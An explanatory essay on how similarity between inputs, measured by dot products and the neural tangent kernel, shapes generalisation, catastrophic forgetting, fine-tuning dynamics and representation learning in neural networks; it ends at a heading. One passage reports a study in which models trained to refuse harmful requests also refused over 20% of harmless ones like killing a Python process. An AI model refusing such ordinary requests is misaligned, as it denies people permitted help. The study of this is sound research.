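# How similarity in training data shapes what neural networks represent, and when that leads to generalisation or failure

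## What similarity, representation and generalisation mean in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to turn inputs into outputs. Generalisation is its behaviour on inputs that were not among those examples, and it depends largely on which inputs the network treats as alike. For example, a network that has learned some facts about plants and animals might then be taught that a robin can fly. If it handles sparrows much as it handles robins, it will now also answer, correctly, that a sparrow can fly, although it was never taught this. If it handles penguins in the same way, the same mechanism will lead it to answer, wrongly, that a penguin can fly.

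The penguin example is invented, but in *Are theories necessary to constrain concepts?*, Rogers and McClelland (2000) recorded the same kind of error. They trained a small network on what each of 21 plants and animals is, can do and has. The set included the robin, sparrow and penguin. Most of the plants had leaves, but the pine did not. After 1,500 epochs (rounds of training), the network had received the correct answer about the pine 150 times, yet its output still strongly indicated that a pine has leaves. The output became correct only as the network's internal pattern for the pine grew less similar to its patterns for the other plants.

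### Weights, loss and data

A network consists of units, each of which holds a number, its activity. Units sit in layers: the input layer holds the example, the output layer holds the answer, and the hidden layers lie between them. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit drives the other. In the network that Hinton (1986) described in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, unit j adds up the activities y of the units below it, each multiplied by its weight,

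x_j = Σ_i w_ji y_i

and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1 with y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j)).

Training requires a measure of how wrong the answers are, the loss. Hinton defined it as half the squared difference between the actual output y and the desired output d, summed over all output units j and all training cases c:

E = ½ Σ_c Σ_j (y_jc − d_jc)²

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, it computes the slope ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and then moves the weight the other way, by Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where the learning rate ε is a small positive number. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) introduced backpropagation in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. This procedure computes the slopes by working backwards from the output layer,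 so the weights into the hidden units change too.

An input's representation is the pattern of activity it produces in the hidden units. The network's learned weights determine this pattern, so it changes whenever training changes them. All inputs pass through the same weights, so a training step that corrects the answer for a robin also shifts the answers for other inputs. Hinton pointed out that the shift reaches concepts with similar activity patterns, and he described this as automatic generalisation.

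The training set consists of the examples used to adjust the network's weights. Researchers hold back other examples as a test set and measure generalisation by the network's accuracy on them. In the classical theory of learning, which Batterman and Woodward (2025) discuss in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, training and test examples all come from one unknown probability distribution over inputs and labels. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution. Inputs from a different source, or of a different kind, are out-of-distribution, and a network with excellent test accuracy may do badly on them. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, gives the example of vision models that have trouble identifying a horse on anything other than grass, because horses in the training photographs so often stood in pastures. A plausible explanation is that grass had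 become part of what made two photographs similar for the network. Language models have a comparable weakness with familiar words in new contexts.

### Four things that go by the name of similarity

Writers on neural networks use "similarity" to mean at least four things, and an explanation that holds for one can fail for another.

Before any learning, the similarity between inputs depends on how the data are encoded. The word *cat* is close to *car* if words are encoded by their letters, but close to *dog* if they are encoded by traits such as furry and four-legged. In his experiment, Hinton deliberately gave each person in the data a separate input unit, so that every pair of people was equally similar as inputs.

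Similarity of correct outputs is how alike the correct answers for different inputs are in the training data. In Rogers and McClelland's data, every plant has the same correct answer for what it "can" do, which is only to grow, but the answers for what it "is" differ because plants vary in size and brightness. After training, the plants had almost identical patterns for "can" and more varied patterns for "is" in the hidden layer that combines an item with the kind of question.

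Tasks, meaning whole mappings from inputs to outputs, can also be similar. Adding one to a number has much in common with adding two, but it is hard to say how much, and harder still for tasks on natural data. Theorists avoid this problem with a teacher-student model, in which one network, the teacher, labels a set of inputs and a second network, the student, trains on those labels. Each teacher defines a task, and theorists choose the teachers' weights, so they can set the similarity of two tasks exactly, for example as the cosine between the two teachers' weight vectors.

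Finally, two inputs can have similar representations, meaning that they produce similar hidden activity. In an ordinary layered network, this kind of similarity affects the output most directly, because the output layer receives only hidden activity. Training changes how similar the representations are.

A single measure of similarity, even a perfect one, cannot determine which facts should generalise from one item to another. *Categories, Hierarchies and Theories* describes a 1986 experiment in which Gelman and Markman showed preschool children a brontosaurus, a hippopotamus and then a triceratops. The experimenters called the triceratops a dinosaur, but it looked more like the hippopotamus. Children who had learned that the dinosaur has cold blood and the hippopotamus warm blood tended to follow the category and say that the triceratops has cold blood. Among children who had learned that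 the dinosaur weighs ten tons and the hippopotamus one, most either guessed one ton for the triceratops or were unsure. No single score of similarity between the three animals fits both results. The same problem arises in a neural network, and Rogers and McClelland addressed it by letting the kind of question change the hidden pattern, so that the same two items could be close for one question and far apart for another.

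### Dot product, cosine and distance

A representation is a list of numbers, or vector, and we can compare two vectors in several ways. Suppose a network has only two hidden units, and three inputs produce the representations A = (1, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (2, 2).

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For B and C it is 4 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 8. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions. B has length 4 and C has length √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, so their cosine is 8 / (4 × 2.83) ≈ 0.71. Distance is the length of the straight line between the two points, here √((4 − 2)² + (0 − 2)²) ≈ 2.83. A high dot product, a high cosine or a low distance means that two vectors are alike.

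| Pair | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.71 | 2.24 |
| B and C | 8 | 0.71 | 2.83 |

The most similar pair is B and C by dot product, A and B by cosine, and A and C by distance. The measures disagree because the vectors differ in length. If all three vectors had length 1, the dot product would equal the cosine, the squared distance would equal 2 minus twice the cosine, and all three measures would rank the pairs in the same order. Vectors of hidden activity seldom have equal lengths, so the claim that two representations are "similar" is incomplete without the measure used.

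The dot product is especially important in the theory of learning. A unit's total input is the dot product of its weights and the activities of the units that feed into it. The neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output for another, is a dot product of gradients.

### Where the question comes from

*Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (Shepard, 1987) proposed that the probability of a person or animal carrying a learned response over from one stimulus to another decays exponentially with the distance between them in a psychological space. The probability is roughly e^(−kd), where d is the distance and k sets the steepness. With k = 1, it is 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.14 at distance 2. Shepard derived the curve from an assumption, restated in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and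 Kannappan, 1990), that the learner takes the first stimulus to belong to a region of stimuli with the same consequence but does not know the region's location, size or shape. The farther a second stimulus is from the first, the fewer of the possible regions include it.

Shepard chose the distances in this law, which are not physical distances, so that a single monotonic curve would relate them to the observed generalisation. The tendency to generalise more between near stimuli than far ones is therefore partly built into the method. His discovery was the shape of the curve and the fact that one curve fits so many kinds of stimuli. The law also has support beyond the laboratory's simple tones and colours. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) reports judgments from 2,406 participants in the United States on three sets of natural images. But as *Generalization,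 similarity, and Bayesian inference* points out, the original formulation covered only generalisation from one known stimulus to one new one, and only stimuli that can be points in a continuous space.

A network can produce a curve of nearly this shape without reasoning about regions. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* traces an approximately exponential curve to a network that codes each stimulus by its features and by every pair of features. Two identical stimuli with three features share six units, three for the features and three for the pairs. If they differ in one feature, they share three units (two features and one pair). If they differ in two, they share one unit, and if they differ in all three, they share none. The overlap falls steeply at first and then flattens, as an exponential does.

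In that model the researcher decides what the units stand for. In 1986 Hinton trained a network that learned this for itself. His data were two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and twelve people each. They yield 104 facts, such as that Colin's aunts are Jennifer and Margaret. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to activate the right relative or relatives. The 24 input units for people connected to the rest of the network only through a bottleneck of six hidden units. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes and held out the other four.

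The six units came to code features that were not in the inputs. One unit separated the English from the Italians, another coded a person's generation, and another coded the branch of the family. Most of the units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar representations, and the network could apply what it learned about one family to the other. It answered all four test questions correctly in one run and three of the four in a second run from different starting weights. Raw correlations between inputs and outputs could not have supplied these answers, because the person in each test question had never occurred with the correct answer in training and had occurred with other answers. The network also showed a trace of the penguin error, slightly activating the matching person in the wrong family in every test case.

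Eight test answers are weak evidence, and Hinton did not claim to have a general theory of when such generalisation is correct. He inferred the role of the shared representation from the weights, without altering the representation to see whether the answers would change.

Three years later McCloskey and Cohen reported that training a network on new material can erase what it learned before. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They first trained a network on the 17 sums that involve a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five learning trials, its accuracy on the ones had dropped to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network gave no correct answers. People who learn a second list of word pairs also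 forget some of the first, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the sudden loss catastrophic interference, and suspected that it was caused by the single set of shared weights that also makes generalisation possible.

The scoring was strict and counted only exact recall. Hetherington and Seidenberg found afterwards that a network that seems to have lost everything can often relearn the old material very quickly, although French adds that later work also found deeper losses. The link between generalisation and interference was already known from an older, simpler type of network, the linear associative network. According to *Perspectives in Memory Research*, such networks generalise to patterns that resemble the stored ones, and their stored items interfere with one another, especially when they are related.

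### Three influences and a causal question

Which inputs a network treats as similar depends partly on the structure of its data. Batterman and Woodward argue that large networks have enough parameters to fit almost any set of labels, so a general limit on what they can fit does not explain their success on new images. They look for the explanation in regularities of the images, such as brightness tending to change slowly within an object. On their account, training may well favour smooth functions, but this preference helps with new images because images are smooth.

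How a network generalises a new fact also depends on the representation it already has. Rogers and McClelland taught their network the same kind of new fact at different stages of training, changing only the weights into the new output unit to preserve the earlier representation. When the fact was taught after 500 epochs, it spread to every item in the same broad category. Later in training, its spread depended on whether it concerned what the item is, can do or has. The remaining influence is the order of training, which was decisive for the ones in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment because the network had mastered them before it was trained on the twos.

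None of this shows that similarity causes generalisation. Two inputs may get the same answer because their representations are alike, or their representations may have become alike because the network was trained to give the same answer for both, as with the plants that can only grow. Both can also happen, at different points in training. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change the similarity, keep everything else fixed, and see whether generalisation changes. The experimenter also has to specify in advance whether the similarity is between inputs, outputs, tasks or representations, and how it will be measured, because it is nearly always possible to find some respect afterwards in which two things, such as a robin and a penguin, are alike.

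## How learning one example changes the answer to another

When a small training step corrects a network's answer for a robin, the change in its answer for a sparrow depends on the learning rate, the error on the robin, and the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between the two inputs.

### The one-step formula

Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, here a single number, and let y be the correct answer. With the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², the slope of the loss for any weight is the error, f(x) − y, times the slope of the output for that weight. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of these output slopes, one per weight. A step of gradient descent on (x, y) with learning rate ε therefore changes the list of weights w by

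Δw = −ε (f(x) − y) ∇f(x)

Another input x′ has its own gradient. If the weights change only slightly, the output for x′ changes by the dot product of ∇f(x′) and Δw:

Δf(x′) ≈ −ε K(x′, x) (f(x) − y), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are to a learning system, and this K is the neural tangent kernel. K is large when the same weight changes would raise the outputs for both inputs, zero when correcting one output doesn't change the other, and negative when raising one output lowers the other.

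In a linear model, f(x) = w · x, the gradient is the input, so K(x′, x) is the dot product x′ · x and the formula is exact. Suppose x and x′ both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.8. All weights start at zero, so both outputs are 0. If the model is trained on x with a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the output for x to 0.1 and the output for x′ to 0.08. Every later step keeps the same ratio, so when the output for x reaches 1, the output for x′ is 0.8.

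Whether 0.8 is a good answer depends on the label of x′. If the label is 1, the step has reduced the error on x′ from 1 to 0.2 without any training on x′, but if it is −1, the step has increased the error from 1 to 1.8. The formula does not include the label of x′, so if K is the same for the sparrow and the penguin, the step that makes the network correctly predict that the sparrow flies also makes it wrongly predict that the penguin does.

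In a network with hidden layers, K includes the dot product of the two inputs' representations. This is because the slope of the output with respect to an output weight is the activity of the hidden unit feeding that weight. Multiplying each unit's activities for the two inputs and adding up the products gives the dot product. The weights in earlier layers add a second term, which depends on whether changing them would alter the two representations in similar ways. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) separates the two terms for language models, which are networks that assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

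Tomihari found that the average cosine between representations of different texts was 0.61 in the model Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If all the dot products are positive, the representation term of a step that rewards a token favours that token above all others in every context, even where it is unsuitable. Only the term from the lower weights can then distinguish between contexts. Tomihari suggests this as a reason why models give less varied answers after training by reward. But the cosines varied widely, and some pairs of texts in the Qwen model had a cosine of only 0.04.

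### When the kernel stays fixed and when it moves

K depends on the weights, so it can change during training. In the lazy regime K hardly changes, so the initial network determines how every later correction will spread. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, K changes substantially in response to the data. The difference is one of degree. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) defines training as lazy when the output changes almost linearly with the weights at each step and the gradients stay close to their values before training.

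Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that the kernel stays constant during training in an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled random starting weights. Roughly, when very many hidden units contribute to an output, each weight has to change only slightly for the output to reach its target.

A network with a single hidden unit is at the opposite extreme. Let the unit's activity be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the output be a times that activity. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dot product of 0, and the kernel between them is w₁ × w₂. If w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = −0.1 and a = 0.1, the kernel is −0.01, so raising the answer for one input slightly lowers the other. Training on both inputs in small steps until both outputs equal 1 brings w₁ and w₂ to about 0.84, and the kernel changes sign, ending at about 0.71. A correction to one input now moves the other in the same direction, although the inputs haven't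 changed. The regimes can also leave different distances between the final representations, since lazy training largely preserves the initial distances.

### Which patterns a fixed kernel learns easily

When a network's kernel stays fixed, training the network on squared loss is equivalent to kernel regression. Its answer to a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, f(x′) = Σ αᵢ K(x′, xᵢ), with the weights αᵢ chosen to fit the training answers.

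Some sets of answers are much easier to fit than others. Take the two inputs with cosine 0.8 again, but train on both at once. Their kernel values form the matrix

| | x | x′ |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.8 |
| x′ | 0.8 | 1 |

An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the pattern is scaled. Here the pattern (1, 1), in which both inputs have the same answer, has eigenvalue 1.8, and the pattern (1, −1), in which they have opposite answers, has eigenvalue 0.2. At each step, gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along a pattern by 1 minus the learning rate times the eigenvalue. With a learning rate of 0.5, that factor is 0.1 for equal answers and 0.9 for opposite ones. The error therefore falls to 1% in two steps if both targets are 1, but takes 44 steps to do so if the targets are 1 and −1.

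Eigenvalues also determine how many examples the learner needs. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, worked with eigenfunctions, which are patterns of answers over all possible inputs instead of a particular training set. From P examples, kernel regression recovers on average a share Pλ / (Pλ + κ) of a pattern with eigenvalue λ. The number κ depends on P, on all the eigenvalues and on the ridge, a penalty that discourages complicated functions. For a kernel with only two patterns, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and a ridge of 1, their equations give these shares:

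| Training examples | Eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalue 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% |

Learning a target that lies along the stronger pattern takes about ten examples, while learning one along the weaker pattern equally well takes about a thousand. Canatar and colleagues call the fit between a target and the strong patterns task-model alignment. They measure it with C(ρ), the proportion of the target's power (its squared size) in the ρ strongest patterns. In the two-pattern example, a target with 95% of its power in the stronger pattern has C(1) = 0.95.

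Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on photographs of handwritten digits, using the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. Telling 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues for the two pairs of digits were too similar to explain the difference, but C(ρ) rose faster for 0s and 1s. The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones, even though the derivation assumes a very large number of examples. The comparison of C(ρ) is less rigorous evidence because the two tasks use different images, and Canatar and colleagues call it a heuristic explanation.

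A kernel can therefore suit one task and not another on the same inputs, and inspecting the kernel alone cannot show which task it suits. When labels are noisy, adding examples can raise the error before it falls again. Kernel regression never learns a part of the target with eigenvalue zero, and that part has the same effect as noise. This is one way a fixed kernel can fail on new combinations of familiar parts.

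### Three factors in a language model

A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary. It computes a score for every token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break the effect of one training step into three factors. For the next token after a text x′, the change in the logarithms of the probabilities π is

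Δ log π(x′) ≈ −ε A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the prediction gap on the training text x, which is the model's probabilities minus a target of 1 for the correct token y and 0 for every other token. It replaces the error in the earlier formula and shrinks as the probability of y approaches 1. K is the neural tangent kernel, now a matrix because each logit has its own gradient. A subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change, which keeps the total probability at one.

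Suppose there are only three tokens, *yes*, *no* and *maybe*. After x, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the correct token is *yes*, so G is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If K multiplies each entry by 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1, the logits after x′ change by +0.04, −0.024 and −0.016. If the model's probabilities after x′ are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the average logit change weighted by those probabilities is −0.0072. Subtracting this average from each logit change gives the approximate changes in log-probability, which are +0.047, −0.017 and −0.009. The probability of *yes* after x′ therefore rises from 20% to about 21%.

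Over many steps, the three factors can have opposing effects. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) fine-tuned several small language models on 5,000 questions with preferred answers, and tracked the probabilities of other answers to 500 of those questions. Rephrased versions of the trained answer became more likely at first and then less likely. Ungrammatical answers, such as the trained answer with its words shuffled, became steadily less likely. Ren's explanation is that K raises the probability of similar answers while normalisation lowers the probability of every competing answer, and that the effect of K weakens as G shrinks.

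Answers to *other* training questions also became more likely, and unlike the rephrasings they continued to rise. Ren tentatively suggests that this may contribute to hallucination, in which a model gives false information, because phrases from the answer to one question turn up in the answer to another. In these experiments, Ren inferred the size of K from how similar two answers were in meaning and how many edits separated them.

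In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated K itself. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but all three also refused over 20% of harmless requests that only sounded harmful, such as how to "kill" a Python process (a running program). The kernel similarity between the two kinds of request was high and stayed fairly stable throughout training, so training a model to refuse a harmful request also raised the probability that it would refuse a harmless one.

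Lu and colleagues then added a preliminary stage of training that pushed the representations of harmful requests away from those of harmless but alarming ones, and report fewer mistaken refusals afterwards. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because they changed the similarity before teaching the refusals. But they took 250 harmless requests for the preliminary stage from XSTest, which also supplied 250 harmless requests for one of their five tests, so the result on that test is weak evidence about new requests.

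### The squeezing effect

Similarity does not explain every unintended change. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Researchers had noticed that if DPO runs for too long, even the preferred answers can become less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect.

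The effect follows from G and A. To push an answer down, training reverses the sign of G, which raises the logit of every other answer in proportion to its current probability. The most likely answer gains the most, and because the probabilities must sum to one, less likely answers can lose probability. Suppose four one-token answers have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and training pushes down the last one, with the learning rate times K equal to 1. The new probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.02%. If the preferred answer started at 20%, it loses almost a third of its probability, even if it doesn't resemble the rejected answer, and the training that pushes it up has to make up the loss.

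The effect depends on the rejected answer's starting probability. Pushing down the answer at 70% instead would make the other three more likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, likewise links the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that already had a low probability.

### Does a fixed kernel describe fine-tuning?

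Fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, may show lazy behaviour because the weights usually move only a little. Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 language tasks with an earlier generation of models that fill in missing words. They computed the kernel from the weights before fine-tuning, used it for kernel regression and compared the result with real fine-tuning.

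Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel performed well only when they phrased the task as a meaningful blank to fill in, for example by adding "This is ___" to a film review and comparing the scores for *great* and *terrible*. In those cases, a fixed kernel also often described how fine-tuning proceeded. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because filling in a blank resembles the model's original training, so the model starts with small errors and needs only small changes. A model with a new, randomly initialised output layer lacks this advantage.

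More recently, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked the kernels of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B while fine-tuning them to judge the sentiment of financial text. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The size of the kernel changed, but its cosine with the initial kernel, treating each matrix as one long vector, stayed above 0.99. The theory still holds if only the size changes, because doubling every entry of K has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Wang and colleagues prove that training with a fixed kernel and rescaled time approximates the real training, with an error that depends on how far the cosine falls below 1.

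A cosine of 0.99 still permits a deviation of about 14% of the initial kernel's scale. The large eigenvalues also dominate the cosine, so patterns with small eigenvalues can change considerably with little effect on it. In the example of two inputs with cosine 0.8, suppose that training doubles the smaller eigenvalue from 0.2 to 0.4. The old and new matrices still have a cosine of 0.994, but the network learns to give the two inputs opposite answers twice as fast. When a task depends on distinguishing such similar inputs, a kernel that is nearly constant by this measure might still predict learning poorly.

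Wang and colleagues also used the initial kernel to select training data, adding 9,000 similar general examples to the 1,000 they had for each specialised field. The average score rose by 8.7 points for the Llama model and 5.1 for the Qwen model, compared with less than one point when they used the specialised data alone. Part of that gain must come from having ten times as much data, since even randomly chosen additions helped. Kernel-based selection beat random selection, but it followed a first round of filtering by the distance between representations, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the kernel alone.

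### Large steps and moving kernels

The one-step formula is an approximation, and its error grows roughly with the square of the step size. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, both equal to 1, outputs 1 for an input of 1. The kernel of this input with itself is 2. If the target is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the formula predicts that the output will rise by 0.2, and it actually rises by 0.21. With a learning rate of 1, the predicted rise is 2 and the actual rise is 3, so a step ten times as large increases the error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.

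Because K(x′, x) equals K(x, x′), the approximation implies that a small step of plain gradient descent on one example changes the loss on a second as much as a step of the same size on the second changes the loss on the first. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (Matelsky, Ungar and Kording, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning separate copies of a network on single examples. In a small image network, the influences were roughly symmetric. In the language model Phi-3, trained on invented facts, they were generally asymmetric and depended more on shared words than on meaning.

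A single small step of plain gradient descent has symmetric effects whatever the current kernel, so the asymmetry does not show that the kernel changed during training. It may have arisen because the steps were too large or because the training method was not plain gradient descent. Adam, a common method that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, has a different kernel. For early training with Adam, Malladi and colleagues derive K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · sign(∇f(x)), which keeps only the signs of the training example's slopes and is not symmetric. Which inputs count as similar therefore depends on the training method as well as on the network and its data.

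Small steps do not guarantee a fixed kernel either. In the network with one hidden unit, the kernel would still go from −0.01 to 0.71 even if every step were tiny. The one-step formula remains accurate if K is recomputed at each step, but using the initial K for the whole of training gives the wrong prediction. A kernel that stays stable during fine-tuning also does not explain why the model already treated two inputs as similar, because the original training had shaped that kernel from random weights.

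## How correlations in the data become the geometry of the representation

A network with random initial weights does not usefully represent which inputs are alike, so it has to learn this from its training data. The clearest mathematical account of this learning is for deep linear networks, which have at least one hidden layer and whose units pass on their total input unchanged. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the learning equations of such a network exactly. They found that it learns the correlations between inputs and outputs at different times, starting with the strongest, and that each one adds a direction to the hidden representation along which inputs can differ.

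For an input x, the hidden activity is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers. The hidden layer changes the order in which the network learns, but it does not let the network compute anything new, because a single matrix, W₂W₁, could produce the same outputs.

### The modes of a small dataset

Suppose the data cover a robin, a sparrow, a salmon and a cod. Each animal has its own input unit, so no two inputs overlap. The network has to learn 12 properties: four that both birds have (such as feathers), four that both fish have (such as gills), and one for each animal alone, such as the robin's red breast. A property has the value 1 for an animal that has it and 0 for one that does not. Subtracting each property's average over the four animals leaves only the differences between them:

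| Property | Robin | Sparrow | Salmon | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 4 bird properties | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| Each of the 4 fish properties | −½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| The robin's own | ¾ | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| The sparrow's own | −¼ | ¾ | −¼ | −¼ |
| The salmon's own | −¼ | −¼ | ¾ | −¼ |
| The cod's own | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ | ¾ |

This table is the input-output correlation matrix Σ, which records how strongly each output goes with each input. Singular value decomposition splits it into independent parts, or modes:

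Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ

Each mode pairs a pattern over the animals, v, with a pattern over the properties, u, and has a strength s, its singular value. The four animals have three modes:

| Mode | Robin | Sparrow | Salmon | Cod | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds against fish | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ | 3 |
| Robin against sparrow | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Salmon against cod | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

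Multiplying each property's row by a mode's animal pattern, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives one number per property. The mode's strength is the square root of the sum of these numbers' squares. For birds against fish, the numbers are 1 for every bird property, −1 for every fish property and ½ or −½ for the animals' own properties. Their squares add up to 9, so the strength is 3. For robin against sparrow, only those two animals' own properties give nonzero numbers, and the strength is 1.

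Subtracting the averages affects the order of the modes. In an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, Saxe and colleagues keep the properties as ones and zeros. The strongest mode is then uniform and reflects only how common each property is, while the split between animals and plants comes second.

### How a mode grows

Each mode has to pass through both layers of the network. Let c be the strength with which the input layer's weights transmit it and d the strength with which the output weights do. If the learning rate is small, the two change according to

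τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

where τ sets the time scale. Each layer's growth is proportional to what the other layer already transmits, so a mode that is weak in both layers grows very slowly. Small random starting weights make c and d roughly equal, and the mode's overall strength in the network, a = cd, then follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a small value a₀ and levels off at s:

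a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

A mode of strength s reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the mode of strength 3 reaches half its height at time 1.33 and the modes of strength 1 at time 3.45. In the four-animal example, one unit of time is 1 divided by the learning rate, in epochs, so at a learning rate of 0.01 these times are 133 and 345 epochs.

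For much of this time, there is little visible progress. The bird–fish mode has a strength of only 0.02 at time 0.5, but by time 2 it has reached 2.95. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) had already derived such long plateaus and sudden transitions for deep linear networks. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus and spread the transitions further apart. For example, reducing a₀ tenfold delays the strong mode by 0.38 and the weak ones by 1.15.

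### Broad distinctions first, and the errors in between

The hidden layer reflects the modes the network has learned so far. An animal's coordinate along a mode is √a times the animal's entry in v, up to a rotation that differs between networks. When only the bird–fish mode has grown, the robin and the sparrow have nearly the same representation, and they move apart later.

The network's answers about individual properties can get worse before they get better. The red breast belongs only to the robin, but because the robin is a bird, the property also correlates with being a bird. At full strength, the bird–fish mode adds ¼ to the red-breast output for both birds. The robin–sparrow mode adds ½ for the robin and subtracts ½ for the sparrow. With the average of ¼ added back in, the outputs develop as follows:

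| Time | Bird–fish strength | Robin–sparrow strength | Red breast: robin | Red breast: sparrow | Cosine of robin and sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

At time 2, the network's output for "red breast" is almost as high for the sparrow as for the robin, although the sparrow has had no red breast in any epoch of the training data. Gradient descent reduces the total error over all animals and properties, and learning the bird–fish mode reduces it fastest, even though this temporarily raises the error on the sparrow's breast. This plausibly explains why Rogers and McClelland's network predicted that the pine had leaves.

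The theory also explains their other observation, that a new fact spreads less widely when the network learns it later. If training changes only the weights into a new output unit, a fact about animal i spreads to animal j in the proportion hᵢ·hⱼ / |hᵢ|². A new fact about the robin would therefore spread to the sparrow at 93% of its strength at time 2, but only 20% at time 6.

None of this happens in a network without a hidden layer. There, a mode starts at zero and follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so every mode, strong or weak, reaches half its final strength at time 0.69τ. The output for the sparrow's red breast falls steadily from ¼ to 0. The neural tangent kernel explains the difference. In the shallow network, the kernel between two animals is the dot product of their inputs, which is 0, so a correction to the robin never affects the sparrow. In the deep network, it is the dot product of their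 hidden representations, which grow from almost nothing as the network learns from the data. The deep network is in the rich regime, and its growing kernel produces both the useful generalisation and the temporary errors.

Broad distinctions come first only because many properties vary along them. Saxe and colleagues point out that properties such as male and female cut across the tree of species. If the robin and the salmon in the example were male, the sparrow and the cod were female, and 15 further properties depended on sex, the split by sex would have a strength of 4. The network would then separate males from females before it separated birds from fish.

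Noisy data also limit which categories a network can find. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of K_o items and K_f features hidden among N_o items and N_f features. The category's features occur in its items with probability p and everywhere else with a lower probability q. Its coherence is

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_oK_f / √(N_oN_f)

and the network does not learn the category at all unless C exceeds 1. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 features, and p and q are such that the term in square brackets equals 1. A category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it, but one of 35 items and 35 features has a coherence of 0.97 and disappears in the noise. Whether two items become similar therefore depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on what the two have in common.

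### What the theory assumes

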